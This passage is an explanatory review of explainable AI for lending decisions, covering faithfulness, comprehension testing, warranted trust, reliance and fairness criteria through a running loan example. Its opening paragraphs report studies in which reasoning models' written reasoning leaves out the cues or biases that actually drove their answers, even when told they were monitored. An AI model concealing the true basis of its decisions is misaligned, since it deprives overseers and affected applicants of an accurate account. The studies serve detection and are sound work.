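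An agent that reads documents may be harder to check than a model that answers questions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as an email. When the answer followed the preference, every model's written reasoning was less likely to include the decision to follow it if the information came from a tool than if it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The lender's agent gets Dana's credit file through a tool, so its written reasons may leave out what an investigator needs.

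Some studies change the reasoning instead of the question. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into three models' private drafts. Even when the inserted reasoning was blatantly inappropriate and had clearly changed the answer, the models disclosed it in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measured how much each written step changed a small model's chance of reaching its answer. When the prompt contained a hint, the model's answer matched the hint 95% of the time, and most of its written steps made no difference.

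*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for a lender. It compared a model's decisions on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one respect. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. When religion changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

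Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by planting biases in another model. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model had instructions to hide, and correctly did not flag the 40 that the model stated openly. It can't find a bias that nobody thinks to test for, and an edit meant to change only religion may also change something else. But it needs only a model's decisions and stated reasons, so a lender could use it on today's models, which are more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.

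### Testing what people understand

In a prediction task, people see some of the model's past decisions with explanations, then predict its decisions on new applicants. The lender should show a second group the same past decisions without explanations, because people can guess many refusals from what they already know about lending. The lender should also test people on equal numbers of approvals and refusals, because if the model approved 90% of the applicants, anyone could score 90% by always answering "approve". In a harder version, people predict what the model would decide if a detail changed, for example if Dana moved to a band 2 postcode.

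People who can predict a model may still fail to notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate flat prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its outputs but worse at spotting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information. A better test for loan officers is therefore an error-finding task, in which researchers plant mistakes and count how many of them people catch, though it shows less about kinds of mistakes the researchers didn't plant.

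Questionnaires are cheaper, and ask people how far they agree with statements like "I understand the admission algorithm". *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire about individual inputs, developed with 1,440 participants. Its example is a loan refused because of low "income" and "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. A lender could use the questionnaire to find confusing inputs before it builds a model. The questionnaire measures only how well people think they understand an input.

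Feeling that you understand an explanation is weak evidence that you do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. Similarly, Hase and Bansal (2020) found that people's ratings of AI explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them predict a model's behaviour.

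Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding and comparing them. If Dana says she understands her letter perfectly but wrongly thinks a higher postcode band would have helped her, the letter would appear successful on a questionnaire that measured only perceived understanding.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

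| Level | Who takes part | Example for the lender | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Loan officers review applications that include planted mistakes | Whether the result holds for other tasks |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people doing a simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's decisions | Whether officers would do as well at work |
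| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computer measures surrogate agreement | Whether anyone understands the explanation |

Tests at the lower levels cost less, so the lender can use them to reject bad methods before taking up its officers' time. But a good result at a lower level doesn't remove the need to test the explanation with the people who will use it.

*Unifying VXAI* covers only tests that don't involve people. Eighteen of its 41 groups of tests directly measure faithfulness, but few tests have an agreed threshold for a good explanation. The review suggests using several tests and comparing the results with those of random explanations. It also warns against judging a method by the measure it was built to optimise. For example, a program that searches for the smallest counterfactual will do well on a test of how small its counterfactuals are. Only two of the groups had been used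 on explanations in ordinary language, the kind most applicants receive.

One speaker at the Dagstuhl seminar had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications. Nobody can test them all, so Stumpf and colleagues choose tests by purpose. For an audit, they prioritize faithfulness, stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, and the auditor's actual understanding, and leave out how well people and the AI perform together. Separate tests are needed to check whether an explanation leads people to rely on a model sensibly and whether explanations are equally good for different groups.

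### Rudin's argument for readable models

The lender needs faithfulness tests only because its explanation is separate from its model. Rudin argues that the lender should avoid this separation for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, the lender could use the explanation to make decisions instead. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make much the same argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, and would rather have experts verify a system's outputs than explain a black box afterwards.

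Rudin expects readable models to be available more often than people assume. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be readable. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate a readable model would be.

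One reply to Rudin's argument is that an explanation doesn't have to copy the whole model. "With £200 less debt, we would have approved you" can be completely true of a boosted-tree model even though nobody could use it to decide other applications. The argument is therefore very strong against surrogates but much weaker against small claims that the lender can check by running the model. Hatherley and colleagues' defence of simplified explanations is another reply, but it suits a doctor who wants a rough guide better than an applicant who wants to dispute a decision.

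Readable models are much harder to build for images and text, which is a good reason to keep working on post-hoc explanations. That reason doesn't apply to a lender whose data fit into four columns. Even a readable model would need a comprehension test, as the experiment with apartment prices shows.

*Unifying VXAI* reports a suggestion to compare surrogates with readable models trained directly on the data, which would test Rudin's argument. The lender could train a readable model on its repayment records and compare how well it and the boosted trees predict who repays. If the readable model predicts as well, the lender can use it to decide on applications, and all 1,000 refusal letters can give reasons from the model used to make the decisions.

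## Checking whether an explanation produces warranted trust

Loan officers may read a faithful explanation, understand it and still follow the model when it is wrong. Suppose a supplier tells the lender that its new explanation screen increased officers' trust by 20%. The lender can't tell from that figure alone whether the screen helped. If the model is usually right and the officers had been ignoring it, the lender should be pleased. But if the officers already followed it too readily, the screen will probably lead to more bad loans.

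### Trust in a particular contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trusting a system as believing that it will keep to a particular contract and accepting the risk that it won't. A contract is whatever the person expects of the system. A loan officer might trust the lender's model to predict repayment but not to treat ethnic groups alike. The survey question "Do you trust this system?" doesn't specify a contract, so two officers who both answer yes may expect different things.

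The definition of trust includes risk because people with nothing to lose have no need to trust. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

In their account, trust is warranted when it comes from the system's ability to keep the contract. If officers trust a model because its screen looks professional, their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Such trust will still often turn out well, since a company with a large budget may well produce both a good screen and a good model. Distrust can also be warranted, so an explanation that leads officers to distrust a bad model has succeeded.

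Under this definition, we can test for warranted trust by measuring trust, changing how reliable the system is, and measuring trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

The lender could run this test on old applications whose outcomes it knows, so that no real applicant suffers. It would give some officers the usual model and others a deliberately weakened one, and show explanations to half of each group. Suppose officers accept 80% of the usual model's recommendations and 65% of the weakened model's without explanations, and 95% and 93% with them. The explanations would then have made officers more likely to follow both models, but reduced the effect of reliability on acceptance from 15 percentage points to 2. The lender would have to tell officers after each case whether the borrower repaid, because otherwise they might have no way to notice that a model was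 weak.

### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is the trust people report, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how they act on a system's output, for example by following a recommendation. Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" differently, to mean depending on something to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a stool. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the system where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong.

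Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for measuring how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust scores and how often they followed an AI's advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variance in how often people followed it.

Explainability and trust are only weakly linked. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether the trust was warranted.

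Reliance is also harder to measure than it looks. If an officer approves a loan that the model recommended, the officer may have followed the model or may have meant to approve it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice. They therefore ask for a decision before and after the advice, and look at the cases where the two disagreed:

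| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate | Relies too much |
| Wrong | Right | Relies too little | Appropriate |

However, asking people to decide first can change how they use the advice. If the lender's officers normally see the score immediately, the lender should also test them that way.

### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

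Suppose the lender's model recommends 100 loans for approval, and 80 of the recommendations are right. Officers accept or reject each one, first without explanations and then, for a similar set of 100, with them. A bad loan costs the lender five times as much as turning away a good borrower:

cost = right recommendations rejected + 5 × wrong recommendations accepted

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
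|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 80 |
| Cost | 56 | 84 |

The lender could truthfully report that explanations raised the number of correct decisions from 76 to 80, but approving all 100 loans without review would also have produced 80. With explanations, the officers catch 4 errors instead of 12, and the cost rises by half. The explanations would save money only if a bad loan cost less than 1.5 times as much as a lost customer.

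When officers were given explanations, their acceptance of right recommendations rose from 80% to 95%, and their acceptance of wrong ones rose from 40% to 80%. They accepted more recommendations overall but became worse at telling good ones from bad.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. They chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both the explanation and the verdicts.

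People who saw everything accepted 77.4% of the correct advice, while those who saw only the overall advice accepted 67.8%. They rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8% for the other group. They decided correctly more often, 66.9% of the time compared with 61.8%, but they would have been correct 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. At the lender's five-to-one costs, the extra information would have raised the cost per 100 decisions slightly, from about 95 to 98.

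The separate verdicts seem to have caused most of the harm. People followed the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had made sure that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. They ignored disagreements between the verdicts. Written explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of errors caught fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The explanations improved decisions overall, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise bad advice.

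### Readable models and unusual cases

The experiments on flat prices show that a readable model can have the same problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, in which participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants could see how much the model added for each feature, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

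In the first experiment, people who saw how the two-feature model worked said they were slightly more confident in it than people given the eight-feature black box were in theirs. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary flats, although they would have done better if they had followed them.

The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this figure corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

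In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their own estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway towards the model, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Unlike in the earlier experiment, people who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its price for the unusual flat, perhaps because they had already looked at the flat carefully. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so something else may explain the change.

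The fourth experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned some people to see a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people were again worse at correcting the model when they could see its workings. The warning almost eliminated this disadvantage and led people to correct the model more overall. This supports the idea that too much information had caused the problem.

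A lender could use the same idea by warning loan officers when an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data. The warning won't help when the model is wrong about an applicant who resembles people in that data.

### Whether explanations improve on the AI or the person alone

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in many early experiments where explanations seemed to help teams of people and AI systems, the AI was much more accurate than the people. As in the strep throat study, merely agreeing with the AI improved people's results. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, which was still below the 87% the AI scored alone.

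Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some had no help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

On all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task, but on beer reviews and logic questions they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

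The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews, and participants found out after each one whether they had been right, so they may have learned to be careful. If this is the reason, officers will benefit more from explanations when they can recognise some of the model's errors on their own.

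Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that argued for both answers when the AI was unsure. It made people less likely to follow uncertain advice but did not significantly improve their accuracy. When an expert had written these explanations, people rated the AI's help as more useful, but their accuracy still did not improve significantly.

### What the pooled results add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on decisions, and measured effects in standard deviations to compare different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference.

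Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People who classified birds with 81% accuracy alone reached 90% with the AI. People who detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone reached 69% with it, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

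*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, pooled 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This is some reason for optimism, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, and AI agents extracted the data with only limited human checking. A larger average gain can also hide a fall in the number of errors caught, as it did for the lender.

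### Making it easier to check

Some designs try to make people think before they accept advice. In cognitive forcing, for example, people must make their own decision before they see the AI's. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures made people accept wrong advice less often, but also made the system harder to use and less satisfying. The lender might therefore use them only for large loans. The same review reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

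In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when they noticed contradictions in the explanation.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a language model's verdicts on factual claims and let them click to see the documents behind each verdict. Participants said the documents were their most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. This is worrying because people who trust the system more are also more likely to accept its mistakes, which the documents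 could help them catch.

People often don't read the evidence available to them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources may have influenced people partly by looking respectable. For the lender, a link from "one missed payment" to the entry in the credit file would help only if officers opened it, so the lender should count how often they do.

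Most of these experiments also include far more errors than officers would see from a good model. People who see wrong advice in one case out of four have a reason to stay alert, but an officer whose system is wrong once in 200 cases may stop checking. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate the share of errors people would catch at work.

### Whether trust requires interpretability at all

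If explanations so seldom help people catch errors, it is reasonable to ask whether anyone needs them in order to trust a system. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run a system at will and observe its behaviour is both. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system is a tool, so trusting it means expecting it to behave in a certain way.
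2. A clear contract can specify that behaviour as a measurable result, such as "refuses fewer than 5% of good borrowers".
3. Anyone who can run the system on any data can measure the result without seeing inside.
4. Seeing inside a complex system can't replace such tests, because a mechanism that looks right may still behave badly.

The case against necessity is convincing, as the thermometer example suggests, and the case against sufficiency fits the flat-price experiments. Shen allows that reading may be enough for simple models and contracts. Anyone who can read the lender's points formula can calculate any score by hand, but would still need repayment records to know whether the scores predict anything.

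The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the tester has the right data. Suppose the lender's model treats a missing income as zero and so wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 applications has about a 10% chance of including such a case. The lender would have to test about 30,000 applications without finding a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000.

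Someone reading a simple model could find the rule for missing incomes directly. Shen could reply that a tester would also expose the fault at once by entering a blank income, but the tester would have to think of trying it. Shen accepts that interpretability needs less data and is especially good at revealing failures. For example, one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, and anyone who knew this could predict that it would fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon.

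Changed conditions are harder for Shen to address. Before a recession, the lender can run its model on invented applicants who have just lost their jobs, but it can't tell whether the outputs are right because it doesn't know which applicants would repay. Shen acknowledges that people must then infer from substitute data how the model will perform, and that these inferences can be wrong, as when developers wrongly expected early medical models to work equally well at a new hospital.

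In the pneumonia project, reading a model revealed a danger that tests on past patients could not. Someone who could run the model but not read it might also have found the danger by changing only the asthma entry, but not unless they already suspected that asthma was the problem.

Reading the model can't supply the missing outcomes either. It might show the lender that the model relies heavily on past income, which would be a poor guide in a recession, but it wouldn't show how many more borrowers would default. The lender could use what it learned to choose which applicants to test and which loans to limit, then compare predicted with actual defaults every month as the economy changes.

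## Checking fairness, with and without explanations

A lender's model can consistently predict defaults well and still refuse creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. Formal fairness criteria measure such differences, but the same lender can meet one reasonable criterion and fail another.

### One rule, opposite verdicts

Suppose another lender approves everyone who lives in postcode X and nobody else. It has 100 applicants from group A, 80 of whom live in X, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom live there. In both groups, 90% of the applicants in X would repay a loan, compared with 60% of those outside it.

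| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (live in X) | 80 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 27 |
| Refused (live elsewhere) | 20 | 70 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 12 | 42 |
| Everyone who would repay | 84 | 69 |

Three common criteria compare different rows of this table:

- *Demographic parity* means approving the same share of each group. The lender approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails badly.
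- *Predictive parity* means that approved people repay equally often in each group. The lender passes, because 72 ÷ 80 and 27 ÷ 30 are both 90%.
- *Equal opportunity* means approving the same share of the people who would repay. The lender approves 72 of 84 in group A (86%) but only 27 of 69 in group B (39%), so it fails.

The four-fifths test is a looser version of demographic parity. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), US anti-discrimination law treats an approval rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another's as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

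The lender can explain every decision in one sentence: "We approve people who live in postcode X and refuse everyone else." This explanation is completely faithful, anyone can understand it, and it doesn't mention group membership because the rule never uses it. But the rule passes predictive parity and fails equal opportunity, and nobody could work out either result from this explanation without knowing where the two groups live and how often they repay.

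The explanation does identify the postcode. An auditor with only the table would know that the lender turns away 42 good borrowers in group B, but not why. Once people know about the postcode, they can ask why the lender refuses everyone outside X when most of them would repay, and whether income or payment records would predict repayment better.

### Why the criteria conflict

The lender can't fix this by adopting every criterion, because 84% of group A would repay and only 69% of group B. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite proofs that several standard criteria cannot all hold when groups differ in this way. A short formula shows the reason:

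share of approved people who repay = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of the group who would repay. The lender approves a share t of those people and a share f of those who would default. For group A, p is 0.84, t is 0.86 and f is 0.5, which gives 90%.

*Equalised odds* is stricter than equal opportunity and requires both t and f to be the same in each group. If the lender gave group B the same t and f as group A, only 79% of the approved people in group B would repay, because p is lower in that group. The lender would then satisfy equalised odds but fail predictive parity. It could satisfy both only if the groups repaid at the same rate or it never approved anyone who would default.

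Fixing one failure can therefore cause another. The lender could approve 54 more people from group B, chosen at random from outside X. It would then approve 86% of the good borrowers in each group, but only 71% of approved people in group B would repay, compared with 90% in group A. Or it could approve only 30 of the 80 people from group A who live in X. Approval rates would be equal at 30%, and approved people in both groups would still repay equally often, but 50 people in group A would lose their loans and nobody in group B would gain one.

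Some researchers prefer individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike. But somebody has to decide who counts as similar. The lender passes this test if people with the same postcode count as similar, but fails if people with the same finances do.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Many people still expect explanations to make AI fairer. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that covered explainability also discussed fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles and identifies seven recurring claims about the fairness benefits of explanations. It sorts them by whether they concern formal or perceived fairness, and by whether explanations are supposed to reveal fairness or change it. The table adds the strongest objection to each claim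 and what seems to remain true despite it.

| Claim about explanations | Fairness | Role | Strongest objection | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They bring fairness | Unspecified | Unspecified | Auditors can measure outcomes without them, and a rule that everyone understands can be unfair | They may help with a particular kind of fairness, if the claim names it |
| They show whether a model is fair | Formal | Reveal | A model can ignore race or gender and still put a group at a disadvantage through other inputs | A faithful explanation can show that a model uses race or gender directly |
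| They show where unfairness comes from | Formal | Reveal | The search depends on a definition of unfairness and on assumptions about cause and effect | They suggest causes to test |
| They help reduce unfairness | Formal | Change | Removing a suspicious input can hurt the group that developers wanted to protect | They suggest changes, if someone measures outcomes again afterwards |
| They help people judge fairness | Perceived | Reveal | The organisation under scrutiny often chooses the explanation | People can object to an input only if they know about it |
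| They make decisions seem fairer | Perceived | Change | People may come to accept unfair decisions | Better opinions are welcome if the system deserves them |
| They let people apply their own sense of fairness | Perceived | Change | People often follow or overrule a model in the wrong cases | Human judgement may help, but somebody has to test whether it does |

The most common mistake is to check how much a model relies on a protected characteristic, such as race or gender, and treat low reliance as proof of fairness. The postcode lender would get a perfect result because it gives group membership no weight.

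The opposite inference can also fail, because a model may become fairer by using a protected characteristic, as Deck and colleagues point out. For example, students from richer groups can more easily pay for training and retake a university entrance test, so the same score may predict different results in different groups. A model that doesn't account for this could underestimate some students. They also cite work on hate speech, which uses different language depending on the group attacked. Models detect it better when they account for these differences.

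Conflicts of interest make it harder for people to judge fairness from explanations. Deck and colleagues describe an experimental study that found that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal an unfair decision, because it brings fewer complaints. An organisation can also produce explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

Deck and colleagues recommend that anyone making such a claim state which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it helps and who benefits. "Publishing our rule makes our lending fair" doesn't meet this standard. A lender could instead say "Publishing our rule lets refused applicants see that we use postcodes, so they can object", which does meet it and is probably true.

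### What makes decisions seem fair

People's opinions about fairness depend heavily on whether they got what they wanted. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), people who learned that an algorithm had given them a "fail" rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale. Learning that the algorithm's error rates were very biased had a smaller effect. A lender that surveyed only its approved customers would therefore overestimate how fair its applicants consider the process.

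Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied whether the type of explanation matters. They described fictional people whom a computer had refused, for example, a loan or cheap car insurance, and used four types of explanation:

- how much each input counted
- what would have changed the result
- a similar past case
- statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation

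When 325 people each saw only one type of explanation, or none, the type made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw four companies refuse the same applicant, each giving a different type of explanation. These people rated the decision less fair when the company cited a similar past case, especially compared with when it explained what would have changed the result.

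Interviews with 19 people suggest some reasons. One participant objected that a colleague's poor performance didn't mean the next person would also do badly. The same participant approved of a loan refusal because the lender said a higher income or a smaller loan would have changed the decision.

These results are a reason not to choose explanations by how fair they seem. Dana might well find the counterfactual about £200 of debt the fairest, even though it leaves out her postcode. The participants were judging imaginary refusals of other people, and might react differently if they were refused themselves.

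Perceived fairness is more useful if it falls when a decision really is unfair. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it does, using 160 online workers and predictions of reoffending from models trained on COMPAS data. Half the workers saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, and being black raised the risk this model predicted. For the other half, the researchers had adjusted the training data to remove most of this effect. Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions, including two that would have changed, or nearly changed, if the person's race alone had been different.

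Workers rightly rated the original model less fair than the adjusted one and were more critical of cases in which race could change the result. Explanations of single cases showed the difference between cases better than descriptions of the whole model did. The clearest explanation stated that the prediction would have changed if the person had been white.

But this statement lowered ratings only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third considered race a fair or neutral input, and they rated the original model no lower than the adjusted one. The explanation gave both groups the same fact, so the difference in ratings came from their opinions about what is fair. Explaining the postcode rule would probably divide people in the same way.

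The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a similar pattern in a study of how an algorithm shared out benefits. Explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that the shares were uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that they were equal. Other studies in the review found that more transparency improved perceptions or made no difference. A rise in perceived fairness is therefore welcome only if a separate check has shown that the decisions are fair.

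### Whether people correct a biased model

People may notice that a model is unfair without making fairer decisions with it. Goyal and colleagues measured both in an experiment that closely resembles the lending example. They had 350 people judge whether applicants would repay small loans, with advice from a model that favoured men, predicting repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The model used gender directly for some participants, while for others it used the applicant's university and counted women's colleges as a disadvantage.

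Bar charts showing how much each input counted helped people notice the bias when gender was one of the bars, but not when the bias came through the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, which made their decisions less equal.

The participants' comments suggest that the charts gave them reasons to agree with the model. People who saw a women's college count against an applicant wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". People who saw no charts relied more on their own opinions of the colleges. The participants' decisions were still more equal than the model's predictions, so they corrected some of the bias, but the charts made them correct less of it.

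Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test, and told some of them which universities were mostly female. Among people who had the charts, this information made decisions more equal when the bias came through the university, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. People with both the charts and the information made decisions no more equal than people with neither, so the information mainly undid the harm the charts had caused.

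The researchers had added the genders and universities to real loan records, and the participants were not loan officers. Officers might know more about proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic. But they would also see one application at a time, as the participants did, and could not tell from any one of them whether a lender approves 80% of one group and 30% of another.

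*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) found that an explanation can make outcomes more equal without helping people recognise errors. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes, such as labelling female professors as teachers. One model's explanations highlighted gendered words, and the other's highlighted words about the job.

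People who saw gendered words highlighted overruled more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the difference in error rates between men and women shrank. People who saw job-related words highlighted accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the difference grew. Neither group became more accurate or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that highlighting gender made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than highlighting job-related words did.

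The gendered explanations made people suspicious, which happened to help because the errors were in the direction they suspected. People who thought the model was less fair overruled it more often, but not more accurately. If a lender's explanation screen showed only inputs that seem unobjectionable, such as income, its officers would probably be less suspicious, whether or not the model was fair.

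In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 Americans make parole decisions alone, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus a chart of how strongly the AI was biased and against which ethnic group. The gap between each participant's accuracy on black and white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with both advice and the chart.

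Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time about both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce, so the experiment is very weak evidence that the charts made decisions fairer. The charts also made the software significantly harder to use.

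These experiments give a lender little reason to rely on its officers to correct a biased model one application at a time. The lender should measure the bias across many applications and change the model. If it can't change the model because it came from a supplier, it should at least tell officers about the bias and any proxies, then check whether their decisions become fairer.

### When explanations are unfair

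The explanations for a model's decisions can also differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model can meet every standard fairness criterion for its decisions and still reach them unfairly. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to. The lender approves both, but the explanations show that debt counted more against one applicant and income counted more in favour of the other.

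Popoola and Sheppard propose that among people with the same relevant facts, explanations should follow the same pattern in every group:

P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

If this equation fails, either the model treats the groups differently or the explanation method misdescribes the model, and the two problems need different remedies. If the model does count debt more heavily against one group, it will probably reject some members of that group whom it would have approved had they belonged to the other, even if the overall approval rates match. The lender can look for such cases by changing only the group, or a proxy for it, in many applications. If the decisions and scores never change, the explanation method is more likely to be at fault.

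Explanations can also be better for some groups than for others. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that they tend to be worse for minorities, and Deck and colleagues discuss similar concerns about how faithful explanations are for different groups. One likely reason is that a surrogate fitted to all applicants mostly learns how the model treats the majority.

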